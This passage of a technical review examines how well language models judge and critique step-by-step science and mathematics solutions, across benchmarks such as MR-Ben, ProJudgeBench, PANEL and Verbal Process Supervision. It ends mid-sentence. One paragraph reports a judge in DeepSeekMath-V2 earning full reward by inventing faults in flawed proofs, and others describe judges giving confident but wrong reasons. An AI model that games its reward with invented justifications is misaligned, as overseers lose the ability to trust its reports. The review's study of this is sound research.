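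Hard problems also produce more flawed solutions, which makes a report of an error more believable. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui et al., 2026) graded answers to competition-level chemistry problems point by point, and GPT-5.6-Sol earned 23.2% of the marks when it solved each problem in one go. Nearly every such solution must contain a mistake. A judge that always answered "wrong" would usually be right, so the useful part of a judge's reply would be the location of the mistake.

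Guo and colleagues also had the model answer the parts of each problem in order, which raised its score to 28.8%. Giving it the correct result of the preceding part raised the score only slightly further, to 30.4%. Most of the lost marks seem to come from new errors in each part rather than from earlier wrong results, although the two set-ups also gave the model different amounts of earlier work to read. Finding the first error in such a solution would leave most of the others.

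Acting on a verdict brings a further risk, because a solver that revises a sound answer may spoil it. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give a formula from which the break-even point follows. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong at first. The judge flags a share *d* of the wrong answers, and the solver repairs a share *r* of those. The judge also flags a share *f* of the correct answers, and the solver spoils a share *s* of those. Revision reduces the number of wrong answers only if

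e × d × r > (1 − e) × f × s.

With 10% of solutions flawed and Gemini's physics figures, the left side is 0.055 × *r* and the right side is 0.105 × *s*. A solver that repaired every error Gemini located would then increase the number of correct solutions only if it spoiled fewer than 52% of the correct ones Gemini rejected. With 46% flawed, the same solver would increase the number even if it spoiled all of them.

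Polat and colleagues had four models critique and revise their own chemistry answers without tools. Each answer was a single fact, such as a compound's molecular formula or its formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements). Revision did harm on formation energies, where the models corrected 35 wrong answers but spoiled 55 correct ones, and the error rate rose from 31% to 38%. For molecular formulas and crystal structures, the error rate changed by at most one percentage point.

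## Whether the critique names the real fault

A judge can say that a solution is wrong, where it goes wrong, and why. LSR-Ben scores only the first two.

Suppose a rigid container holds gas at 27 °C and a pressure of 2 atmospheres (atm). What is the pressure at 54 °C? A model writes:

1. The container is rigid, so the volume stays the same.
2. At constant volume, the pressure of a gas is proportional to its absolute temperature.
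3. The temperature doubles from 27 to 54 °C, so the pressure doubles to 4 atm.

Step 3 is wrong because absolute temperature is measured from absolute zero, −273 °C. The temperature rises only 9%, from 300 to 327 kelvin, so the pressure rises to 2.18 atm. The table shows four invented replies from a judge.

| Reply | Says it is wrong | Right step | Right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer of 4 atm is too high." | Yes | No | No |
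| "Step 2 is wrong, because pressure depends only on volume." | Yes | No | No |
| "Step 3 is wrong, because a heated gas expands and its pressure stays at 2 atm." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Step 3 is wrong, because it uses Celsius. In kelvin, the temperature rises by 9%." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third reply gives the right verdict and identifies the right step, but a solver that followed it would replace 4 atm with 2 atm and still be wrong. In their instructions for checking a judge's work, Rahman and colleagues list a correct label with a wrong or incomplete explanation as a separate fault from a miss or a false alarm.

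PANEL's judge reads only the latest step, so a correct rejection already shows which step is wrong, but the judge's reason for rejecting it may still be wrong. A judge can also rightly accept a step for the wrong reason. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models often recognised a step in a formal proof as valid but cited equations that didn't justify it. Such errors would not show up in PANEL, because its judge leaves the critique of a correct step empty.

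### Locating and explaining errors in MR-Ben

MR-Ben tests all three abilities in science. Zeng and colleagues collected 5,975 solutions, including 667 in physics, 848 in chemistry and 1,035 in biology. The science questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Three models available in early 2024 wrote the solutions. For each flawed solution, annotators marked the first error, explained it and wrote a correction.

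The judge's verdict on the whole solution counts towards the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If a judge accepts *A* correct solutions and rejects *B* of them, and rejects *C* flawed solutions and accepts *D* of them, then

MCC = (A × C − B × D) / √((A + B)(A + D)(C + B)(C + D)).

A perfect judge scores 1 and random verdicts score about 0. A judge that accepts 80 of 100 correct solutions and rejects 70 of 100 flawed ones scores 0.50. The second measure is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the first error. The third is the share in which it finds the first error and also explains it correctly. Zeng and colleagues combine them into one score:

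MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × located + w₃ × explained.

The weights were chosen to separate the models well and favour the harder tasks, but their values aren't stated. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce Llama3-70B's scores in all three sciences. For GPT-4-Turbo in chemistry, the same weights give 41.7 instead of the published 44.0, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
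|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 62.2 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 17.4 | 19.5 | 20.4 |

These MR-Scores are now mainly of historical interest because o1-preview, the best judge in the study, dates from 2024. The separate measures are more useful because they show how often a judge that finds an error can also explain it. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge located the first error, followed by the percentage in which it also explained the error.

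| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 42.6 / 38.4 | 42.6 / 36.6 | 41.8 / 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-236B | 37.6 / 25.6 | 33.9 / 23.0 | 27.5 / 22.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 / 9.8 | 17.8 / 11.6 | 15.8 / 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 23.3 / 6.0 | 24.5 / 5.8 | 21.8 / 6.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo explained about nine in ten of the errors it located. Llama3-70B, an older relative of the model in PANEL, explained about two thirds in physics and chemistry and five sixths in biology. DeepSeek-Coder-7B explained only about a quarter. It located more errors than Llama3-70B did, but not at a rate far above chance, since solutions have between five and six steps and a random pick would be right nearly a fifth of the time. Asking for an explanation helps show which errors a model located by luck.

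Of the errors they located, all four judges explained the largest share in biology and the smallest in chemistry. This may be because many biology errors are false statements, so a judge that recognises the false statement has already found most of the explanation. A chemistry step may contain a long calculation, and a judge that locates the step still has to work out which part of it is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether judges do better when told that a solution is wrong, using 100 flawed solutions from each subject. With this hint in the prompt, Llama3-70B located 34.6% of the errors instead of 14.5%, and explained 25.7% instead of 9.1%. GPT-4-Turbo's results barely changed. Llama could therefore explain many errors that it had missed without the hint. A self-critic can't be given such a hint, because nobody knows in advance which of its steps are wrong.

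### Who grades the explanations

Because explanations vary in wording, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo grade each one against the annotators' reasons and corrections. Grading is easier than finding the error, since the annotations already identify it.

The researchers checked 100 of these grades and agreed with 92, including 12 of 13 in physics, 15 of 17 in chemistry and all 21 in biology. However, the check covered only solutions in which the judge had already found the faulty step, and strong judges usually explain such errors correctly. A grader that accepted every explanation might therefore have agreed with the researchers nearly as often.

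Earlier results on grade-school mathematics suggest that GPT-4-Turbo is too lenient when grading explanations of errors. In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had both people and GPT-4-Turbo grade such explanations for 1,573 flawed solutions.

| Judge | Errors located | Explanations people accepted | Explanations GPT-4-Turbo accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 823 | 677 | 732 |
| Claude 2 | 331 | 185 | 224 |
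| Llama 2 70B, with extra training | 327 | 99 | 139 |

Human graders found that even GPT-4 gave a wrong reason for 18% of the errors it located, and Claude 2 did so for 44%. GPT-4-Turbo accepted 8% more of GPT-4's explanations than people did, 21% more of Claude 2's and 40% more of those from Llama, the weakest judge. If it was similarly lenient in MR-Ben, the gap between strong and weak judges there is wider than the table shows. But the annotators' corrections may have made GPT-4-Turbo stricter in MR-Ben, where its agreement with people was higher than the 82% in MR-GSM8K.

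Newer studies give the grader stricter rules. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a reason fails if it names an error other than the one the researchers planted, or if it only says that one answer is better. The reply about the expanding gas would fail this test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) requires the judge to identify the same defect as the experts, such as the exact false statement or the missing condition. "Step 3 misapplies the gas law" would probably fail because it doesn't mention Celsius. PANEL's first sample critique is similarly vague and would probably fail too.

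Some research doesn't grade the reasons a critique gives. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports the "critique performance" of a model that criticises its own steps, but it measures only whether the verdicts are right. GPT-5-mini labelled the steps because no human labels were available.

### Naming the type of error in ProJudgeBench

ProJudgeBench gives less direct evidence, because Ai and colleagues scored error types but not explanations. For each of 400 problems, they collected solutions from five models and added a reference solution, giving 2,400 cases, or 600 per subject. Six people trained in the subjects labelled the 50,118 steps.

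GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 44.89% on error types, well below its 85.10% on verdicts. It did best on reasoning errors, at 52.94%, and much worse on knowledge errors, at 16.11%. Part of this gap may come from a tendency to choose the "reasoning error" label, which is also the most common one in the benchmark.

The two overall figures don't show how well GPT-4o explains the errors it detects. The paper doesn't say whether missed errors count against type accuracy. If they do, GPT-4o could have flagged 45% of the wrong steps and named the right type every time, flagged all of them and named the right type less than half the time, or anything in between. A wrong type also doesn't always mean a wrong explanation. A judge might correctly say that step 3 of the gas solution uses Celsius but label it a reasoning error, while the annotators call it a knowledge error.

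Calling every step correct would give the baseline of 78.4% only if 21.6% of the steps were wrong. But the paper also reports an average of 6.6 wrong steps out of 20.8 per solution, which would make 32% of the steps wrong and lower the baseline to 68%.

The average of 6.6 wrong steps per solution most likely covers only flawed solutions. If 21.6% of the 50,118 steps are wrong, there are about 10,800 wrong steps, enough for about 1,640 solutions with 6.6 each. This is possible because up to 2,000 of the 2,400 solutions could contain errors (the other 400 are the reference solutions). The paper's breakdown by subject and difficulty also supports the 21.6% figure. Weighting each group's error rate by its number of steps gives 21.6% overall, and weighting it by the number of solutions gives 21.4%. The 78.4% baseline therefore seems right.

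Only two of the ten models listed without extra training beat the 78.4% baseline of accepting every step. GPT-4o beat it by 6.7 points and InternVL2.5-38B by less than half a point. The other eight may still be useful, because a judge that catches many errors but also rejects some correct steps can score below 78.4% and be more informative than one that accepts every step.

GPT-4o's accuracy would probably be lower without the correct final answer, which the prompt gave to every judge and which PANEL's judge lacks.

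### Why the easiest subject changes

Most judges in ProJudgeBench were more accurate in biology and chemistry than in physics and mathematics. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, judged 84.1% of biology steps and 77.1% of physics steps correctly. In LSR-Ben, by contrast, most judges did better in physics than in biology or chemistry.

Ai and colleagues suggest that biology and chemistry often rely on facts and fixed rules, which models can check more easily than a long derivation. This may be true of correct steps, but it doesn't fit GPT-4o's poor results on knowledge errors, which are more prominent in those two subjects. Several differences between the benchmarks could also have caused the reversal.

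- **Scoring.** ProJudgeBench averages over all steps, and most of them are correct, so a judge that recognises true statements about biology can score well without finding many false ones. LSR-Ben's F1 score gives much more weight to finding the error.
- **Share of wrong steps.** About 20% of the biology steps in ProJudgeBench are wrong, compared with 22% in physics. Calling everything correct would therefore score about 2 points higher in biology, which accounts for roughly a third of Qwen's 7-point gap.
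- **Problems.** ProJudgeBench includes images, which lowered the accuracy of open models, and competition problems. LSR-Ben's science problems come from a text-only multiple-choice benchmark.
- **Judges.** The models in ProJudgeBench are older than the best ones in LSR-Ben and probably weaker at the calculations that physics requires.

MR-Ben supports the last explanation. GPT-4-Turbo had nearly the same MR-Score in all three sciences. The o1-preview model, which reasons at length before it replies, scored higher than GPT-4-Turbo by 19.4 points in physics, 16.6 in chemistry and only 9.4 in biology. How the subjects rank therefore depends on the model judging the solutions, and it isn't safe to assume that biology is generally easier to check.

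### Right verdicts with wrong reasons in newer models

The best recent evidence on explanations comes from mathematics. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts analysed 888 university-level proofs written by models and separated fatal errors from easily repaired slips, such as a mistake in notation. Judges then gave a verdict and a reason for each proof, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded their replies against the expert analysis. Its grades agreed with those of experts 96.7% of the time.

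| Judge | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with an adequate reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh setting | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a flawed proof, it failed to give an adequate reason about a quarter of the time. Across all 11 judges, the share of flawed proofs counted as correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points once the judge's reason had to match the actual error. At least on difficult proofs, stronger models still sometimes detect an error without explaining it correctly.

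Some of these rejections probably rest on unfounded objections to proofs that happened to be flawed. GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs, almost always because it was too strict about conventional omissions or notation. If it raised unfounded objections at the same rate in the 44.9% of flawed proofs for which it gave no adequate reason, it would reject 9.5% of all flawed proofs for a bad reason, which is about half of its 18.2-point drop. Claude seldom objected to valid proofs, and its drop was only 2.9 points. Incomplete reasons could explain much of the rest of GPT-5.5's drop, because the grader marked those down too.

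Training can also improve the reasons without improving the verdicts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first rewarded a judge for giving proofs the same scores as experts did. The judge could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by inventing faults, as long as its score was right. When they also rewarded it for naming real faults, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores were no more accurate than before. A model trained to rate the analyses measured their quality, so the size of the gain depends on how accurate its ratings were.

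Readers can't rely on a critique's internal logic to reveal a wrong verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, had people read judges' explanations for wrong verdicts and say which verdict each one supported. The explanation supported the judge's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and the correct verdict in only 2%. The benchmark doesn't focus on steps in science solutions, but the gas example shows how the same thing could happen there. "A heated gas expands, so its pressure stays at 2 atm" is a coherent argument, and a reader has to remember that the container is rigid to see the error.

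## Using critiques to choose the next step

A critique can be useful even when the reason it gives is wrong. If the solver has several versions of its next step to choose from, a mistaken objection to a bad version still makes it more likely to choose a better one. PANEL uses critiques only for such choices.

### One round of the search

At the start of each round, the solver has the problem and the steps it has chosen so far. In the method that Li and colleagues describe, the round then has three stages:

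1. The solver writes five candidates for the next step. One comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The others come from random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that lets less probable tokens through some of the time.
2. The same model judges each candidate separately and writes a critique.
3. The model reads all five candidates with their critiques and picks one, which becomes the next step.

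The rounds continue until a chosen step gives the final answer.

Suppose a stone falls from rest at a height of 45 m, with g = 10 m/s² and no air resistance. How fast is it moving when it lands? The first round might look like this invented example.

| Candidate for step 1 | Verdict | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Energy is conserved, so mgh = ½mv². | Correct | Empty |
| The fall takes 45 / 10 = 4.5 s. | Incorrect | "This divides a distance by an acceleration. The time is √(2 × 45 / 10) = 3 s." |
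| v² = 2 × 10 × 45 = 900, so v = 30 m/s. | Correct | Empty |
| The speed grows by 10 m/s every second. | Correct | Empty |
| The stone falls at a steady 10 m/s. | Incorrect | "Gravity accelerates the stone, so its speed is not constant." |

The judge rejects two of the five candidate steps. Correct steps get empty critiques, so the solver has to choose among the other three by their content. It can also ignore the judge's verdicts and pick a rejected step.

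PANEL has no stage for repairing a step. The second critique contains the right time, 3 s, but the solver can't use it to rewrite the candidate. If all five candidates contain a mistake, the solution has to continue from one of them. A misconception can easily appear in all five, because they come from one model given the same text. If the candidates were independent and each wrong half the time, all five would be wrong in only 3% of rounds.

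### The selection rule

Let s be the problem and the steps so far, c₁, …, c₅ the candidates and q₁, …, q₅ their critiques. A search guided by a process reward model (PRM), V, gives each candidate a number and takes the highest:

k = argmax V(cₖ | s).

PANEL has no such number. The solver picks candidate k with probability

p(k | s, c₁, …, c₅, q₁, …, q₅),

which is simply how likely the model is to name candidate k after reading everything.

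A PRM scores each candidate separately, whereas PANEL's solver can compare them. It could take into account that the third candidate above finishes the problem and the fourth barely starts it. But its choice might also depend on irrelevant things, such as the order of the candidates.

Li and colleagues write the PRM's objective for a whole solution as the expected sum of its step scores. A plain sum favours long solutions, since every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Zhao and colleagues also add up step scores, but they subtract a fixed penalty for each step to counter this. PANEL's objective replaces the score with a "utility function" of the critiques and the choice. The method never calculates this function, which stands for whatever preference the solver already has, so the formula describes the method but gives no reason to expect good choices.

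### What a round costs

One round takes 11 model calls: five to write the candidates, five to judge them and one to choose. A six-step solution takes 66 calls, compared with 36 without critiques.

Li and colleagues also compare PANEL with majority voting, in which the solver writes five complete solutions and the most common answer becomes the final answer. Voting takes five calls, but each one produces a whole solution. PANEL's five candidates for each of six steps add up to roughly the same amount of solution text, so the difference in computation is much smaller than the 66-to-5 ratio of calls. PANEL still has to write its critiques and choices, and every call processes the problem and earlier steps again unless the software stores that work. The researchers call the comparison fair, but they don't report how much computation either method used.

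### Results on GPQA Diamond

The table gives the number of questions each method answered correctly. The three numbers in each cell are for biology (19 questions), chemistry (93) and physics (86).

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, by subject | Total of 198 | Llama-3.3-70B, by subject | Total of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 9 / 18 / 24 | 51 (25.8%) | 12 / 39 / 50 | 101 (51.0%) |
| Vote among five solutions | 7 / 26 / 27 | 60 (30.3%) | 12 / 41 / 49 | 102 (51.5%) |
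| Solver picks a whole solution | 7 / 21 / 32 | 60 (30.3%) | 12 / 38 / 53 | 103 (52.0%) |
| Solver picks a whole solution after critiques | 7 / 25 / 32 | 64 (32.3%) | 12 / 38 / 54 | 104 (52.5%) |
| Solver picks each step | 11 / 25 / 30 | 66 (33.3%) | 12 / 37 / 53 | 102 (51.5%) |
| Solver picks each step after critiques (PANEL) | 10 / 30 / 37 | 77 (38.9%) | 12 / 40 / 56 | 108 (54.5%) |

In the fourth row, the 8B model's counts of 32 for physics and 64 overall are approximate. The paper reports 37.6% and 32.5%, which don't correspond to whole numbers of questions, so these are the nearest counts.

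PANEL answered the most questions correctly overall with both models. Compared with choosing steps without critiques, it answered 11 more correctly with the small model and 6 more with the large one. All of the net gain came from physics and chemistry. In biology, PANEL got one fewer right with the small model and the same number with the large one, though 19 questions are too few to show whether critiques help there. In chemistry, the large model did slightly better with plain voting than with PANEL.

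The paper's list of methods describes the version without critiques as an earlier technique based on beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once, but a figure caption describes it as PANEL with the critiques removed. The gain isolates the effect of the critiques only if the caption is right.

Chance could also explain some of the improvement. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 percentage points (seven questions) for either PANEL score. Comparing two methods on the same questions can be more precise, depending on how many answers changed. If critiques turned b wrong answers into right ones and c right answers into wrong ones, the gain is b − c, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c). A gain of 11 is at least two standard errors only if no more than about 30 answers switched between right and wrong. For the large model's gain of 6,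 no more than 9 can have switched. Li and colleagues don't report b or c. Chance alone is a less likely explanation because both models improved, but the large model's gain is weak evidence by itself.

The amount of computation PANEL uses matters more for the small model. Voting raised the small model's total from 51 to 60, and more votes might have raised it further. The large model answered only one more question correctly with five votes, so a few extra votes would probably not have closed the gap to PANEL.

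### Results on competition mathematics

Li and colleagues also tested 45 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The large model solved 11 with PANEL and 8 when it chose steps without critiques. It also solved 11 with voting, although the researchers write that PANEL surpassed all the other methods here. The small model solved 2 with PANEL, 2 without critiques, and 4 when it critiqued whole solutions.

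The researchers also let each method try a problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With eight attempts, the small model solved 25.3% of the problems using PANEL and 13% writing ordinary solutions. Critiques raised the large model's score by 5.9 points to 40.3%, also with eight attempts. PANEL found right answers to more problems, but a user without an answer key would still have to work out which attempt to trust.

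The small model's single-attempt scores also varied between tests. It scored 3.5% without PANEL and 6.1% with it in this test, compared with 0% and 4.4% in the main results.

### Which choices the critiques change

Li and colleagues measured how often the solver chose a different step with critiques than without them. For the small model on GPQA Diamond, the first choice differed in 66.2% of questions, but the fifth differed in 0.5%. On AIME, the share fell from 62.2% at the first step to 31.1% at the second and 6.7% at the third. The researchers suggest that early decisions shape the rest of the solution.

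Part of the fall may come from how choices were counted. The GPQA percentages match 131 and 1 out of all 198 questions. If some solutions ended before the fifth step, their missing choices must have been counted as unchanged.

A different choice is also not necessarily better informed. Two people picking at random from five candidates would disagree 80% of the time. Critiques changed the first choice in about 131 questions, but the number of right answers rose by only 11. Many of the changes probably replaced one acceptable first step with another, such as energy conservation with the equation v² = 2gh in the stone problem.

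### Whether accurate verdicts caused the gain

PANEL's scores don't measure its verdicts, and there is reason to doubt them, since Llama-3.3-70B located few of the errors in LSR-Ben.

In an experiment with a related model, the verdicts depended heavily on the instructions. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, used Llama-3.1-70B to label steps for training a PRM, giving it definitions of good and bad steps and the correct final answer. They read 30 of the solutions it had accepted and agreed with 83% of its labels. When they removed the definitions and the answer, agreement on these solutions fell to 7%. PANEL's judge is given a standard of correctness and a list of errors but not the correct answer, so its instructions fall between these two conditions.

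PANEL could still work with a poor judge, because the critiques only have to be right somewhat more often than chance about which candidates are worse. Or the extra text might lead the solver to compare the candidates more carefully, even if the critiques are wrong. Shuffling the critiques, so that each candidate came with a critique of another one, would test this. If the score stayed at 77, the content of the critiques wouldn't matter. Li and colleagues did not run this test, but when they replaced the 8B judge with the 70B model, the small solver's score fell to 32.3%, which is hard to explain if the gain came from better verdicts.

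### Comparisons with trained reward models

The PANEL paper claims in its abstract to outperform "traditional scalar reward-based methods", although it tests no trained process reward model (PRM). Other researchers have tested PRMs on science questions, but not against PANEL.

The closest match in solver is the VersaPRM study, which also used Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng and colleagues had it write 16 solutions to each question from MMLU-Pro and compared plain voting with *weighted* voting. In weighted voting, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its lowest step score, so the winning answer is the one with the largest value of

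Σ (lowest step score of each solution that gives this answer).

| Subject | Plain voting | Weighted by a mathematical PRM | Weighted by VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.5% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 75.4% | 75.7% | 80.0% |

The mathematical PRM, trained on human labels that OpenAI collected, helped a little in physics and chemistry and hardly at all in biology. This supports the complaint that PRMs trained on mathematics transfer poorly. VersaPRM, which was trained on wider data, beat plain voting by 4.6 to 7.5 points. PANEL beat voting with the same solver by 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The gains are similar, and they come from different questions and numbers of solutions, so they don't show which method is better. VersaPRM also had the advantage of training on other questions from MMLU-Pro.

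Zeng and colleagues also used VersaPRM's numerical scores to guide step-by-step searches, as PANEL does with written critiques. Averaged over all subjects, these searches beat plain voting too. With a different solver, Zhao and colleagues found smaller gains from their science PRM, which beat voting over eight samples by 1.5 to 2.1 points on three benchmarks in biology and chemistry.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, come closest to comparing written critiques with numerical scores. They trained a verifier, ThinkPRM, on only 1,000 mathematics examples to reason in writing about each step before judging it. They also trained a conventional process reward model (PRM) from the same base model on about 712,000 step labels. They then used each verifier to weight votes among complete solutions that Qwen-2.5-32B wrote for the 86 physics questions in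 GPQA Diamond. With 32 solutions per question, weighting by ThinkPRM gave an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than weighting by the conventional PRM, a difference of about seven questions.

This favours written checks over plain scores, but for a different reason from the one behind PANEL. Selection uses only the number at the end of ThinkPRM's analysis, so the writing must have helped by improving the verifier's judgement rather than by informing the solver. Training also contributed. Khalifa and colleagues found that untrained models often judged poorly, sometimes looping endlessly or solving the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. In their tests on mathematics, changing a few words in the prompt could change the F1 score by 3 to 4 points.

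### A later search on the same questions

No independent team appears to have rerun PANEL on science questions. In the nearest later experiment, *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines self-critique with a mathematical PRM. The solver writes several candidates for each step, and the PRM helps pick one. If the chosen step scores below 0.9, the solver criticises and rewrites it up to five times, keeping a new version only if the PRM scores it higher than the old one.

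On GPQA Diamond, this search gave Llama-3.1-8B little benefit. The model scored 30.4% without it and between 28.3% and 34.3% with it, depending on the number of search paths and on whether voting or the PRM chose the final answer. PANEL's 38.9% is higher, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, including this search's use of a PRM developed for mathematics. Other solvers gained more. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, rose from 30.3% to as much as 41.4%.

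Without any search, Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.4% in this paper and 25.8% in the PANEL paper. The 4.6-point difference is nearly as large as the 5.6 points that critiques added in PANEL, so prompts, sampling settings and luck can evidently matter about as much as the method being tested. Chang and colleagues ran each of their main experiments once, and when they repeated some under identical settings, the GPQA results sometimes varied considerably.

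In another test, the solver always accepted its rewritten steps. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was lower than with no rewriting, and it fell further with more rounds. When the PRM had to approve each change, accuracy rose for about five rounds and then levelled off. PANEL avoids the risk of always accepting rewrites because it keeps every candidate step available until the solver chooses one.

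### Verbal Process Supervision

In April 2026, a method appeared that relies entirely on rewriting and has no such approval stage. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calls it Verbal Process Supervision, or VPS. It works as follows:

1. The solver writes a complete solution.
2. A judge labels every step as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and explains how to fix the faulty ones.
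3. The solver writes a new solution after reading the old one and the critique, with instructions to keep the correct steps.

The process runs for a fixed number of rounds unless the judge ends it early by declaring that everything is correct. Unlike PANEL, VPS lets the solver use a correction such as "the time is 3 s" and shows the judge what each step leads to.

The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond. In the first pairing, GPT-5.4 was both judge and solver, with high reasoning effort as judge and low effort as solver.

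| | GPT-5.4, judged by GPT-5.4 | Nemotron-3-Super, judged by GLM-5.1 | GPT-OSS-20B, judged by Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20B, judged by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 92.8% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Judge alone | 92.8% | 86.2% | 84.3% | 80.1% |
| After 1 round | 87.9% | 56.6% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| After 2 rounds | 94.4% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 63.1% |
| After 3 rounds | 93.9% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 71.1% |
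| After 4 rounds | 94.9% | 61.1% | 67.7% | 72.2% |

The best result, 94.9%, is 2.1 points, or about four questions, above GPT-5.4 alone. Chen puts the uncertainty of a single run at ±3.6 points and warns that repeated runs are needed to confirm the gain. After one round, all four solvers scored below their stated baselines. Nemotron's best score after any round was 18.1 points lower than when it worked alone. In the last three pairings, the judge's own answers would have been more accurate than the solver's after any number of rounds.

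Chen attributes Nemotron's drop to a mismatch between the two models' styles of reasoning, but did not test this. The drop could also come from rewriting solutions that were already sound, or from baselines measured under different conditions. The GPT-5.4 results give some reason to suspect the baselines. The paper lists the same 92.8% for low and high effort, which would be a coincidence if they were measured separately. Voting among five low-effort solutions scored only 89.9%, although voting usually does at least as well as a single answer. If low-effort GPT-5.4 scores below 92.8%, VPS improved it by more than 2.1 points, and the 87.9% after one round may not have been a drop. The gain over high-effort GPT-5.4 would still be about four questions.

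The AIME results raise a similar problem. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, had a baseline of 26.7% on 30 problems and reached 90.0% after three rounds of VPS. This looks like an enormous gain, but voting among five solutions reached 88.9% without any critique. Such a jump is very hard to explain if 26.7% was the model's true accuracy. The chance that five attempts include at least one right answer would average at most

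1 − (1 − 0.267)⁵ = 79%,

and a single right answer often loses the vote. Something other than weak reasoning probably lowered the baseline, such as solutions that ran out of space or answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Compared with voting, VPS gained about one percentage point.

These baselines also affect the evidence for the paper's main prediction, that VPS helps most when the judge is much stronger than the solver. Chen reports a correlation of 0.90 between the size of the gain and the judge's lead over the solver. The correlation is 0.64 across all 11 pairings that have a baseline, including those for mathematics and programming. It reaches 0.90 only if the two GPT-5.4 pairings, in which judge and solver have equal baselines, are left out. The measure is also biased because both quantities subtract the solver's baseline, so if that baseline is too low, the gain and the judge's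 lead both look larger.

The paper also claims that critiques of individual steps work better than general comments. In Reflexion, the same judge wrote a short reflection without mentioning specific steps, and GPT-5.4 scored 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, 8.5 points below VPS. But the Reflexion judge saw only the final answer, whereas the VPS judge read the whole solution, so the difference could come from what the judge read as well as from how specific its comments were. In a fairer test, the judge would read the full solution under both methods.

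### Continuing from the first flagged error

After a critique, a solver can resume from the first flagged sentence instead of rewriting the whole solution. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) tested this on 55 wrong solutions that the model Olmo-3-32B-Think had written for 39 problems. The same model criticised each solution, and the researchers cut the text at the first sentence it had flagged, inserted the critique there and let the model continue. As a control, they cut solutions at a fixed depth and added only a remark that the reasoning needed correcting.

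On the 19 problems that the model had never solved in eight attempts, it succeeded about twice as often with the critique as in the control. A critique at the right place can therefore help a model solve problems it would otherwise keep getting wrong. However, the model could see the reference solution when it wrote the critiques, which no judge can do on an unsolved problem. The researchers also cut the text at a different place in the control, so some of the benefit may come from removing the faulty part of the solution rather than from explaining the error.

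## Judging one's own steps and judging another's

In self-critique, the judge has only the knowledge that the solver used to write the step. The main argument against the method starts from this fact:

1. A wrong step often comes from a gap in the solver's knowledge.
2. The judge is the same model, so it has the same gap.
3. The judge will therefore tend to accept the step.

Defenders of self-critique reply that many errors are careless mistakes rather than gaps in knowledge, and that checking a step can be easier than producing it. Each side is partly right, as a chemistry problem shows.

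Suppose a chemist treats 0.20 mol of (R)-2-bromobutane with sodium azide. R and S label the two mirror-image forms of a molecule. The azide ion attacks from the side opposite the bromine and turns the molecule inside out, like an umbrella in the wind, so the product has the S form. The solver makes two mistakes:

- "The molar mass is 137 g/mol, so 0.20 mol weighs 0.20 × 137 = 24.7 g." It weighs 27.4 g.
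- "Azide takes the bromine's place, so the product keeps the R form."

If a model gets a multiplication wrong once in fifty tries, a judge that redoes it will catch the error about 98% of the time. But if the model has learned a reaction mechanism incorrectly and gives the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 attempts, working it out again will usually confirm the mistake.

Checking is sometimes much easier than solving. Finding the concentrations in a chemical equilibrium can mean solving a cubic equation, while testing a proposed answer takes only substitution. Checking the mechanism isn't easier in this way, because the judge and the solver both need the fact that the molecule inverts. If the model has learned this fact but didn't use it in its solution, the mention of reaction mechanisms in PANEL's chemistry prompt might be enough of a reminder.

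The argument is therefore strongest for false facts and misunderstood principles. The reply is strongest for miscalculations and misread problems, where everything the judge needs is in front of it. Suppose a share *g* of errors comes from gaps that the judge always misses, and it misses a share *m* of the others. Its overall miss rate is then

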